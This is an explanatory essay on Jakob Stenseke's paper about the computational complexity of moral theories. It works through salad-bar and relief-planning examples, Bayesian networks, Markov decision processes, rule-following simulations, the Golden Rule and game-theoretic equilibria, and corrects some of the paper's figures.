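# Stenseke on the computational complexity of ethics: can a machine or a mind compute what morality asks?

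## What the paper asks, and the ideas from complexity theory it uses

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, measures how much work a problem takes and how fast that work grows as the problem gets bigger. Normative theories are general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong. The best known are consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, and virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2024) treats the demands of each theory as problems for a computer and asks how the work needed to meet them grows. Most of them turn out to take too much work to meet exactly, and he concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which says that morality has to stay within what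 agents can feasibly compute.

Stenseke works in practical philosophy at Lund University in Sweden. He posted *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* as a preprint in February 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence Review* published the finished 90-page article in March 2024. His doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), covers the same theme along with designs for artificial moral agents.

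Stenseke writes for machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethics into machines. Its members have long debated whether a machine could be a moral agent, mostly by arguing about human capacities such as free will, human-like rationality and conscious experience. Stenseke thinks this debate doesn't help engineers, because nobody can yet define free will or consciousness in computational terms, which leaves designers with nothing to build or test. He also complains that machine ethics lacks shared benchmarks. A system may handle the few dilemmas in its designers' own experiment, but nobody can tell whether it would handle bigger ones. Complexity theory helps with both problems, because its results hold for every program that could solve a given problem. His example is a self-driving ambulance, which has to choose both well and quickly. The paper doesn't settle whether only conscious beings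 can be moral agents, but the limits Stenseke looks for would apply to a computer whether or not it was conscious.

Very little of the mathematics is new. Stenseke's summary table in the preprint lists about forty results and credits all but the first two to earlier researchers, some of whom wrote in the 1930s. Those two just count the ways of combining or ordering *n* actions. His own contribution is the claim that following moral theories involves solving the problems these results describe. The theorems are therefore mostly reliable, and the main thing to check is whether the problem in each theorem is really the one a person or machine must solve to follow the moral theory.

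### Counting steps at a salad bar

Stenseke introduces complexity with a salad bar, an example he adapts from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues. A diner wants the tastiest salad and can rate each ingredient from −10 to +10. The diner can easily do this by walking along the bar once and taking everything rated above zero. With *n* ingredients, this takes *n* looks. Computer scientists write this as O(*n*), meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to *n*.

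The diner then rates sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple above 9 each, but −10 together. When ingredients can clash like this, the ratings of single ingredients don't determine the rating of a salad, so the diner has to rate whole salads. Each ingredient is either in the bowl or out of it, so *n* ingredients give 2^*n* combinations, or 2^*n* − 1 without the empty bowl. A bar with 30 ingredients offers 1,073,741,823 salads, and rating them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

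Complexity theorists count steps instead of seconds because the number of steps depends much less on the machine. A computer from the 1960s and a new one both have to go through the same 2^*n* − 1 salads. More generally, most computer scientists accept that if one reasonable machine solves a problem in *t* steps, any other reasonable machine needs at most *t*^*c* steps, for some fixed number *c*. This is called the invariance thesis.

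Faster hardware also helps little. Each extra ingredient doubles the number of possible salads, so a diner who thinks a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

| Ingredients | Looks, picking one by one | Salads to compare | Time at one a second | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
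| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years | 1 second |
| 50 | 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 60 | 60 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 billion years | 37 years |

Stenseke gets the last of these figures wrong. He writes that a diner who imagines a billion salads a second would need roughly 37 billion years for 60 ingredients. The answer is about 37 years, and 37 billion years is how long it would take at one salad a second. If anything, the correct figure supports his argument better. At one salad a second, 30 ingredients take 34 years, so a billionfold speed-up only lets the diner get through 60 ingredients in about the same time. With 90 ingredients, even the faster diner would need some 39 billion years.

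By convention, complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that never exceeds a polynomial in the input size *n*, such as *n*, *n*² or *n*³. They call it intractable if no such algorithm exists, either provably or on a widely believed conjecture. Stenseke grants that this convention is rough. A problem whose best algorithm takes *n*^100 steps counts as tractable, though nobody could run that algorithm in practice, while an exponential algorithm is practical for a small input, such as a salad bar with five ingredients and 31 possible salads.

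### Problems harder than this one

The standard complexity classes cover yes-or-no questions, so it helps to rephrase the salad problem as one: does this bar offer a salad that rates at least 9? One taste is enough to check whether a given bowl does, but finding such a bowl may mean going through the whole list. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose yes-answers it can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which is written P ≠ NP.

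A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Stenseke counts the salad problem as NP-hard because of its link to subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. A salad bar can encode subset sum if each ingredient stands for a number and a salad tastes better the closer its total comes to the target. Anyone who can find the best salad can then solve subset sum.

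The diner's problem can be hard for two different reasons. If tasting is the only way to learn anything about a salad, the diner may have to taste every one, because any untasted salad might be the best. That holds whether or not P equals NP. The conjecture matters when the diner has the taste rule in a short written form, as in subset sum, because a clever algorithm might then work out the answer from the rule without tasting every salad.

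Nobody has yet proved P ≠ NP, but on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the version of the conjecture for computations built from addition and multiplication. Researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Five days after the release, *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), in The News International, still described P versus NP as unsolved. The new proofs lend some support to Stenseke's assumption that P ≠ NP.

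Some problems are probably harder than anything in NP. The class PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Comparing every salad may take the diner billions of years, but it needs little memory, because the diner only has to remember the current salad and the best one so far. In a typical PSPACE problem, a rival takes turns with the diner in deciding what goes into the bowl, and the problem is to determine whether the diner can force a good salad whatever the rival does. A single good bowl doesn't prove that the diner can, because the rival might have played differently. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists expect them to stay intractable even if P turned out to equal NP.

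Undecidable problems are harder still. The ordinary salad bar problem can always be solved given enough time, but no algorithm answers every instance of an undecidable problem correctly, however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop is undecidable. Suppose some program could always answer it correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever. Either way the prediction is wrong, so no such first program can exist. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, and the result holds however fast the hardware is.

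The standard classes describe the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size. A hardness result therefore means that no fast method works at every salad bar, but the one in front of the diner may still be easy. If nothing clashes and tastes simply add up, for example, the one-by-one method finds the best salad in *n* looks.

The other qualification is that the difficulty may come from only one feature of the input. Suppose a bar has 60 ingredients, of which five clash with one another, while the other 55 each add the same taste whatever else is in the bowl. The diner can compare the 32 ways of using or leaving out the five, then look once at each of the rest. That takes 87 steps, while comparing every combination of the 60 takes more than a billion billion. Such problems are called fixed-parameter tractable. Their running time has the form *f*(*k*) · *n*^*c*, where *k* measures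 the feature that causes the difficulty (here the number of clashing ingredients), *n* is the size of the input, *c* is a constant, and *f*(*k*) can grow arbitrarily fast. The running time stays manageable as long as *k* is small, and Stenseke notes that many NP-hard problems have algorithms of this kind.

### Where a moral theory fits in

Real diners start with a few ingredients they know go together and add one or two more. This gets them a salad nearly as good as the best one without comparing a billion options. Stenseke concludes that we must distinguish a problem from the way someone solves it, and he borrows a scheme for doing so from the vision scientist David Marr.

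Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level defines the problem by its inputs and the outputs they should produce. The algorithmic level gives a method for solving it, and the implementation level describes the physical system that carries out the method, such as neurons or circuits. At the salad bar, the problem consists of the ingredients, the taste ratings and the goal of making the best salad. Comparing every combination is one possible method, and the diner's brain is the implementation. Anyone who claims that a mind or a machine solves a certain problem must also accept that some algorithm solves it and that some physical system can run that algorithm. A theorem about algorithms can therefore count against a claim about what an agent does.

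A moral theory is harder to place in this scheme because it is an account of both what is good and how to act. Stenseke considers three interpretations.

In its broadest form, the problem is "do what is moral", and a moral theory is a general method for solving it. The Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative look like such methods. This framing fits moral philosophers' ambition to cover every case, but Stenseke sees no way to state a problem that broad as precisely as complexity theory requires.

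A narrower reading makes the theory a method for particular dilemmas. Take the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people only by an act that kills one. The dilemma is the problem, and consequentialism and deontology are rival methods for dealing with it. One could then ask which method is cheaper to run. But asking which one gives the morally better answer already requires a view about which theory is right. Stenseke also doubts that the dilemma stays the same when the theory changes. Imagine a situation in which the agent knows everyone's obligations and nothing about outcomes. A theory of duties can give a verdict there, and a theory of outcomes cannot. (He calls the case undecidable for the second theory, though what is missing is information, and no theorem about algorithms comes into it.)

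So he settles on the third reading, where the moral theory defines the problem. For consequentialism, for instance, the input is a set of possible acts and the value of their outcomes, and the output is the act with the highest value. Any algorithm that returns that act will do. The problem then has the precise input, precise output and clear test of success that a complexity analysis needs.

He also argues that the other two readings presuppose this one. An agent that applies a theory to all of life must be able to apply it to particular dilemmas, and to do that it must be able to work out what the theory requires in its own terms. If this last task is undecidable, the wider ones are too. The argument applies to an agent that reaches its verdicts by computing what the theory requires. Worst-case results don't rule out an agent choosing the right act by habit in most cases.

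### What Stenseke holds fixed

Several modelling choices stand behind the results. Whether they suit ethics is easier to judge once the results are on the table, so here they are with Stenseke's own reasons:

- Every problem has an exact input and an exact goal, for instance a list of possible acts with a number for the value of each outcome. Real moral problems are messier. Stenseke reasons that they contain at least as much information as the tidy versions, so that the tidy versions give a lower limit on the difficulty.
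- An algorithm has to find the exact solution, and coming close does not count. A strict reading of the theories asks for this, he argues, and anyone who accepts approximations must first say how close is close enough. An approximate method might find an outcome worth 50 when the best is worth 100. Some philosophers will object that morality only asks for permissible acts. He replies that one can make permissibility the exact target, or treat it as an approximation to some moral optimum and face the same question about closeness.
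- The computer is a deterministic Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of a device that follows fixed instructions one step at a time. Stenseke relies on the common view that no other machine is faster by more than a polynomial amount, but he leaves open whether future hardware might prove it wrong.
- P ≠ NP. The NP-hardness results need this assumption before they show that anything is intractable. The undecidability results do not.
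- Time matters more than memory. Using memory takes steps, so an algorithm that runs quickly cannot use very much of it.

He then divides moral machines into three kinds, one for each family of theories. A consequentialist machine, which he calls a causal engine, has to predict the effects of its acts. A deontological machine follows rules. Virtue ethics is about character and hardly looks like a computation, so he represents it by learning from experience, the one part he thinks he can analyse.

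## Consequentialism: the cost of finding the best outcome

A consequentialist has to predict the outcome of each available act and then choose the act with the best outcome. Stenseke separates these two tasks by first assuming that an oracle makes the predictions. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. Here the agent names an act and the oracle returns a number for the moral value of the act's outcome, so the agent only has to compare the numbers.

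### Four problems for an agent with an oracle

In the simplest problem, C1, the agent performs one of *n* acts. It asks the oracle about each act in turn and remembers the best so far, which takes 3 + 5*n* steps by Stenseke's count. At least *n* of these steps are questions, because any act the agent leaves out might be the best. C2 gives each outcome several kinds of value, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, which the agent adds up. With *i* kinds of value, the agent asks *n* × *i* questions, so C2 still takes little computation.

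C3 allows plans of up to two acts. Imagine a relief coordinator after a flood, who can close a bridge, evacuate a hospital, send out boats or open a shelter. Opening the shelter may be worth little unless the boats bring people to it, so the coordinator has to ask about pairs as well as single acts. That makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 questions, or 55 for ten acts. Order can matter too, since closing the bridge before evacuating the hospital traps the patients. Counting both orders of every pair gives *n*² questions, or 100 for ten acts. (Stenseke writes *n*(*n* − 1), which leaves out the single acts, but the growth is still quadratic.)

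C4 allows plans of any length, as long as no act occurs twice. If order doesn't matter, *n* acts give 2^*n* − 1 possible plans. If order matters, the number is *e* × *n*! − 1, rounded down, where *e* is about 2.718. Four acts then give 64 plans: 4 with one act, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four.

| Acts available | C1: one act | C3: up to two acts, order ignored | C4: any length, order ignored | C4: any length, order counts |
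|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7.2 × 10^32 |

Stenseke concludes that no polynomial-time procedure solves C4, though a choice among four acts is still manageable.

### How the agent knows the values

A large number of plans doesn't by itself make C4 hard. The difficulty also depends on how the agent gets the values, which Stenseke's statement of the problem doesn't specify.

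If the agent can only learn values by asking the oracle, and the values follow no pattern, it has to ask about every plan to be sure of finding the best one, even if P = NP. It is like the diner who can only learn by tasting. *Sources of complexity in subset choice* (van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec, 2005) makes the same point about pizza toppings. Asking about a random half of the plans helps little, because the agent will miss the best one half the time.

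Now suppose the agent has a table with one line per plan. The table is 2^*n* − 1 lines long, and the agent only has to read it once. Complexity theorists measure steps against the length of the input, so they count this version as tractable. But the table is useless to an agent with 60 acts, who could never store it. Researchers get around this problem by assuming either an oracle or a short formula for the values, as Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) point out in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*.

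With a short formula, the difficulty of finding the best plan depends on the kind of formula. If the values of the acts add up, the one-by-one method from the salad bar works. The next simplest formula adds a bonus or a penalty for each pair of acts. For 60 acts, it needs at most 1,830 numbers, which fit on a few pages. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best plan in every case.

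van Rooij and colleagues prove that this remains true when every act is worth 1 and every clash between two acts costs 1. In that case, dropping one of two clashing acts loses 1 and saves at least 1, so some best plan contains no clashes at all. To find it, the agent has to find the largest group of acts in which no two clash, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

The best plan is much easier to find if the pairs carry only bonuses. The same is true more generally when acts only reinforce one another, so that adding an act to a bigger plan helps at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. Mathematicians call such values supermodular. Values are submodular if adding an act to a bigger plan helps at most as much as adding it to a smaller one, as when a new clinic opens in a town that already has several. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) notes that flipping the sign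 of every value turns one kind into the other, so finding the best plan under supermodular values is the same problem as finding the minimum of a submodular function. The algorithm in Ene and Nguyen's *A Faster Strongly Polynomial Time Algorithm for Submodular Function Minimization* (2026) finds that minimum exactly with about *n*² log *n* questions. For 60 acts, that is 20,000 questions, give or take a constant factor, while values with no pattern would require more than a billion billion.

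When acts have diminishing returns, finding the best plan is NP-hard, but an agent can get provably close. Suppose that adding an act never makes a plan worse and the agent may perform at most *k* acts. A greedy agent adds one act at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. The best plan has at most *k* acts, and adding all of them to the current plan would close the gap between the two. Because of diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/*k* of it. After *k* rounds, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap is left, which is never more than 37%. The greedy agent therefore gets at least 63% of the best possible value.

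Now suppose acts can also do harm, though no plan has a negative value. If the agent may perform at most *k* acts, the best guarantee known is about 40% of the best plan's value, according to Dutta and colleagues. If there is no limit, it can guarantee half. *Deterministic Algorithms for Submodular Maximization Problems* (2015) gives a method that does this without randomness. Even with no limit on acts, guaranteeing more than half takes exponentially many questions, according to *Bounds on Double-Sided Myopic Algorithms for Unconstrained Non-monotone Submodular Maximization* (2013). *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* (2025) gets nearly half even when the oracle's answers are noisy.

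Some other patterns don't help. Suppose a plan can be scored in several ways, each a sum over its acts, and its value is the highest of these scores. *Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design for Non-Monotone Submodular Objectives* (2019) shows that any useful approximation then takes exponentially many questions. Limits on which acts can be combined can make the problem similarly hard. If acts cost more together than separately and the agent has a fixed budget, *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) shows that the best plan's value is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, even when the values of acts simply add up.

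"Half the best value" is also a problematic standard in ethics, because its meaning depends on where the scale starts. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 people will drown unless someone helps, and the best plan saves them all. If value means lives saved, half the best is 500 rescues. If value means people alive at the end, half the best is 5,000 survivors, and doing nothing meets that standard because it leaves 9,000 alive. A consequentialist who wants to rely on such guarantees therefore has to specify which outcome has zero value.

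C4 takes exponential time because it assumes no knowledge of how acts combine. A relief coordinator usually knows quite a lot about this, but real plans mix acts that reinforce each other with acts that clash, and the general problem for such mixtures is again NP-hard.

### Predicting outcomes without an oracle

Real agents also have to make their own predictions. Stenseke models this with Bayesian networks, a standard tool for reasoning about uncertain causes and effects. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain fact and arrows run from facts to the others that depend on them. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

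His example is a trolley problem with eight yes-or-no facts. A public holiday affects how many operators are at the station. The holiday, the rain and the number of operators affect whether the operators are stressed. The number of operators and their stress affect whether a trolley runs away, which affects whether someone pulls the lever. The lever affects whether the trolley is heading for five people and whether it is heading for one. The eight facts have 256 combinations, so a full list of their probabilities needs 255 numbers (the last follows because they sum to 1). The network needs only 1 + 1 + 2 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22.

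Oddly, once the lever's position is known, whether there is a runaway trolley makes no difference in this network. Adding the two missing arrows would bring the total to 26 numbers, which is still very compact.

A compact description can still take a lot of computation to use. To find the probability that the trolley is heading for five people, an agent could add up the probabilities of all 128 combinations of the other seven facts. With 60 other facts, there would be more than a billion billion combinations.

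In 1996 Dan Roth proved that exact inference is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, whereas NP problems only involve deciding whether one exists. Any logical formula about *n* yes-or-no statements can be turned into a network. Each statement becomes a node with probability 1/2 of being true, and further nodes compute whether the formula is true. The probability that the last node is true equals the number of ways of making the formula true, divided by 2^*n*. Computing that probability exactly therefore gives the number of solutions.

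The same construction shows why approximation can be hard. If the formula has no solution, the probability is zero; otherwise it is positive. A method guaranteed to estimate the probability within a factor of two would distinguish these cases, and so would determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. Stenseke cites a 1993 proof by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that approximate inference is NP-hard in general.

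But Stenseke overstates the difficulty for an agent that only needs to predict effects from causes. The agent can simulate the network by drawing the initial causes at random, then following the arrows to their effects. About 10,000 runs will usually put an estimated probability within one percentage point of the true value, however large the network is.

This method fails in two situations that matter in ethics. The first is when the agent has to reason from evidence back to hidden causes, because it can use only the simulated runs that match the evidence. If the evidence had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, getting 10,000 usable runs takes about 10 billion runs in total. The second is when the agent has to account for rare disasters. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to ten expected deaths, but the disaster probably won't occur in any of 10,000 runs.

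Exact inference is feasible when the network has low treewidth, a measure of how far a diagram is from a simple branching tree. An algorithm can then process a few facts at a time and use each result in the next step. In a chain, where each fact depends only on the one before, it works out the second fact from the first, then the third from the second. In the trolley network, it handles at most four facts at once, which have 16 combinations. With 1,000 facts and the same treewidth, its tables would have at most about 16,000 entries in total.

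Stenseke worries that real causal networks may not have low treewidth. A designer who leaves out arrows to keep the treewidth low may get fast answers about the wrong causes. This objection is fair, but it shows only that some networks are intractable. Whether the networks in actual moral decisions are among them is an empirical question.

### Choosing again and again

Most moral agents also have to act more than once as the situation changes. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an act, and the current state and the act together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an act at each step, that gives the highest expected total reward.

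A doctor sees which of 100 health states a patient is in and picks one of five treatments, 30 times in a row. There are 5^3000 possible policies, a number with about 2,100 digits, but the best one is easy to find. The doctor starts from the last decision and works out the best treatment for each state and its expected value. The doctor then uses those values to find the best treatments at the decision before, and so on back to the start. The calculation takes about 1.5 million small steps (100 × 5 × 100 × 30).

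Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, confirm that such problems can be solved in polynomial time when the agent can always see the state. This is easy to miss in Stenseke, who writes that finite decision processes are generally not tractable. His summary table rates them from PL, a class inside P, to EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder than PSPACE-complete. That range comes from Mundhenk and colleagues (2000), whose *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* covers many variants. They trace the hardness to specific complications, such as a state that the agent can't fully see or a very compact description of the process, neither of which arises when the agent sees everything and has a full list of the states.

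Partial observation makes the problem much harder. If the doctor sees only symptoms, the right treatment may depend on the entire history of symptoms and treatments. With ten possible symptoms at each visit, 30 visits produce 10^30 possible histories of symptoms alone. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that this version is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the problem is still NP-hard when only policies short enough to write down are allowed. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* finds that, for several versions, fast algorithms that guarantee a result within any fixed margin of the best are unlikely or impossible.

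With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. Stenseke takes this result from a 2003 paper by Omid Madani and colleagues, who showed that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy does better than a given target. An agent can partly avoid this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, because the far future then counts for so little that the agent can ignore everything after some date at a small loss. Many consequentialists won't accept discounting, since they think suffering matters just as much when it comes later.

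Stenseke's last example is the restless bandit, named after slot machines whose payoffs keep changing while nobody plays them. He pictures a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any child left alone may get up to mischief. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that finding the best schedule is PSPACE-hard, even when every change is perfectly predictable. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations, since 20 children with five moods each can be in about 95 trillion joint states. Merely deciding whether the best schedule achieves anything is PSPACE-hard, which rules out guaranteeing a result within some fraction of the best. Guarantees become possible if the limit on babysitters only has to hold on average.

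### A standard of rightness or a way of deciding

Many consequentialists would say that this computational difficulty doesn't count against their theory. In *Act-Utilitarianism* (1971), the philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for choosing them. A theory can be correct about the first without supplying the second. Stenseke acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick also meant their principle as a standard of rightness.

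Peter Railton developed the idea in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His sophisticated consequentialist wants to lead the life with the best consequences and decides in whatever way serves that aim, often without calculating. One of his characters, Juan, looks after his wife out of love, without asking each time whether he could do more good elsewhere. But he would change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible.

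Stenseke asks what the point of a moral theory is if it can't inform decisions. He also worries about blame, because if a theory requires calculations nobody can carry out, we will struggle to tell whether someone who caused harm did wrong or just lacked the means to work out what was right.

A moral standard can give quite a lot of guidance to someone who can't find the best act, at least if they can consult an oracle. Two questions to the oracle are enough to show which of two plans is better. Finding one better alternative proves that a plan was not the best and so, on a strict maximizing view, that it was wrong. Proving that a plan was right is much harder, because the agent has to rule out every alternative. A consequentialist can therefore keep finding improvements without ever knowing that there are none left.

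This gets harder without the oracle, because even computing the exact expected reward of one given policy is intractable for partially observed processes, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*. Simulation can still rank two policies if they differ by a clear margin and the ranking doesn't depend on rare disasters. Otherwise, the agent may be unable to use the standard to choose between them, even if the standard is true.

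Bales's distinction protects consequentialism as an account of rightness. Which plan is best doesn't depend on anyone's ability to find it, just as a map has a shortest route whether or not a driver can work it out. The complexity results count only against the instruction to calculate the best act every time, which few consequentialists have given. Stenseke more or less agrees, since he suggests that consequentialism may work better as an ideal than as a strategy for making decisions. But consequentialists still need to say which procedure people or machines should follow instead, and they can't find the best one by comparing them all. They can only test a few candidates against each other, and the candidate they most often propose is a set of moral rules.

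## Following rules and learning virtue: where the cost goes

Following rules seems to take less computation than calculating outcomes. An agent that follows "if a patient refuses treatment, stop" only has to check one condition and take one action, however many outcomes there might be. This is part of the appeal of deontology for machine ethicists. In a 2020 survey that Stenseke cites, 22 of 50 systems had some deontological element. He also mentions a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, in which a second mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgments but not their other judgments.

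### Three studies of what rules cost

Researchers who compared the theories directly got conflicting results. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) defined a condition that an act must satisfy under each of several theories and analysed how long it takes to check. Consequentialism and deontology fell into equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022) that both take exponential time in the worst case.

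Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, found that checking whether a finished plan is permissible can be much harder under one moral principle than another. Under their deontological principle, a plan is permissible if none of its acts is bad in itself. Each act comes with a number for its moral value, such as −1 for pushing a man off a footbridge, so the checker only has to look for negative numbers, which takes linear time. Under their utilitarian principle, a plan is permissible if the agent could not have reached a better final state. Checking this is PSPACE-complete, because the checker has to work out where every other sequence of acts could lead.

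Their do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if the agent could have avoided some final harm by skipping some of the plan's acts. The number of possible sets of acts to skip grows exponentially with the number of acts. Checking whether the principle permits a plan is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as an NP-complete problem, except that "no" answers are the easy ones to check. A single set of skipped acts that prevents the harm proves that the plan is impermissible. Checking a plan against the doctrine of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means, is also co-NP-complete.

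Stenseke's summary that principles of harm avoidance are co-NP-complete is too broad. Lindner and colleagues also consider a principle based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids an agent to let avoidable harm happen. Checking a plan against this principle is PSPACE-complete, because the checker has to consider every plan the agent could have followed instead.

The deontological check is fast because someone has already assigned a moral value to every act. A utilitarian could check plans just as quickly if the input labelled each one "best" or "not best". Checking a plan is also easier than finding one. An agent that must find its own plan for reaching a goal, using only permitted acts, still faces a problem that is PSPACE-complete in general.

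Stenseke and Balkenius ran simulations instead of proving theorems. Their simulated world had ten situations, each with several possible acts. Every act had a random value between −40 and +40, which a program could learn only by trying the act. They compared three programs over 300 decisions:

- ConsExplore tries every act in a situation, then compares all the recorded values each time the situation comes up again.
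- ConsExploit repeats any act that it knows has a positive value.
- ConsExploreDeo explores like ConsExplore, but then stores the best act as a rule for that situation.

All three stabilized after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but chose acts that were only satisfactory. ConsExploreDeo found the best acts, as ConsExplore did, with a twentieth of the computation.

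This saving comes from memory and has little to do with deontology. ConsExplore repeats a comparison whose result never changes, and any program that stored the result would save as much. The stored rules also work only because the same ten situations recur, the program recognises them instantly and the values stay fixed. To learn the rules, the program had to try the harmful acts too. Stenseke and Balkenius accept that such exploration suits only situations where no act is devastating.

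### Paying for a rule in advance

Stenseke agrees that an agent can apply "if X, do Y" in constant time, which doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But the agent must recognise X, and Y must be the right response in every case of X. Meeting these conditions can take a lot of work. "Do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions for a self-driving car, but for a robot in a classroom it covers an open-ended list of ways to hurt a child. A machine can always obey the rule by doing nothing, and the rule gets harder to follow as the machine becomes able to do more.

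Storing a verdict for every situation isn't feasible either, because thirty yes-or-no features already give more than a billion situations. A short rule avoids this by ignoring most of the features, but then someone has to establish that the ignored features never matter. In human law, lawyers and courts do this work when they decide how a rule applies to new cases, which is why ordinary people can follow the law fairly easily.

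Many consequentialists use rules in much the same way. The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed that people should normally rely on moral intuitions and use slower critical thinking to choose which intuitions to have. Machine ethicists have built similar hybrid systems, in which rules exclude some acts in advance or save the machine from recalculating consequences.

Stenseke objects that such hybrids often depend on what he calls optimistic conservatism, the assumption that a rule must be good because it has lasted. Finding out whether another rule would be better means comparing them, which brings back the computation that following a rule was supposed to avoid. The agent also has to know when to stop following the rule and think.

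Still, finding a rule in advance can save a lot of computation. If a rule takes a million steps to find and people use it a million times, the search averages one step per use. This doesn't help when the search itself is infeasible, as with finding the best plan from 60 acts whose values follow no pattern.

### The Golden Rule

Some moral rules include their own justification, so an agent can work out what they require without a list of verdicts. Stenseke's main example is the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", of which he analyses three versions.

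Under the simplest rule, the agent asks whether it would accept having an act done to it. With *n* possible acts and *p* preferences, this takes *n* × *p* checks, so two acts and five preferences take ten. But other people may have different preferences. Kant pointed out that a criminal could use this rule to argue against the judge, who wouldn't want to go to prison either.

The second version uses the preferences of everyone else, which multiplies the work by the number of other people, *o*. For two acts and 8 billion people with five preferences each, the agent needs 2 × 5 × 8 billion = 80 billion checks, which a computer doing a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds. Getting the information is much harder, because the agent has to know how each act affects each preference of each person. It also needs a way to settle conflicts, since hardly any act will suit everyone.

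The third version is recursive, since it requires applying the Golden Rule in the way you would want others to apply it. Stenseke gives no running time for it. What people want from each other's general conduct depends on human capacities, so he thinks an analysis would need a computational description of an adult human. What people want also depends on what they expect. Someone who is completely selfish and expects the same of others has a very easy rule to follow, which is to help nobody. Whether the third version is tractable remains open, because nobody has yet defined it precisely enough to have a complexity.

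### Rules as equilibria of games

Game theory gives a more precise way to study expectations. Suppose two farmers can each either repair a shared dam or guard their own field. If both repair the dam, each gets 4. A farmer who guards gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who repairs alone gets 0. Both repairing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither farmer can gain by switching alone. Both guarding is another, though it is worse for both. Stenseke suggests that a good moral rule is roughly an equilibrium that is good for everyone.

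John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random between their acts. Finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, for the same reason that a path with a beginning must also have an end. A program can reach a solution by following the path, but the path may be exponentially long. Most experts expect no polynomial-time method to exist, though P ≠ NP alone is not known to imply this. A program can, however, find an equilibrium in polynomial time in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

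Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, and so is getting close to it. The farmers have only four combinations to compare, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

Correlated equilibria are easier to find. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal and nobody gains by ignoring their own, as when one driver sees a red light and the other a green one. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities, which a program can solve in polynomial time for any number of players. Stenseke lists finding the best correlated equilibrium as NP-hard in his summary table, but he says in the main text that this result applies to games with a compact description. If the input lists every payoff, a program can also find the best equilibrium in polynomial time, because the total payoff is also linear.

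The full list of payoffs can be enormous, though. With 30 players and two choices each, it has about 32 billion entries. If each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of three neighbours, 480 numbers are enough to describe the whole game. Any usable description of a real society has to be compact, so the hardness result may still matter in practice.

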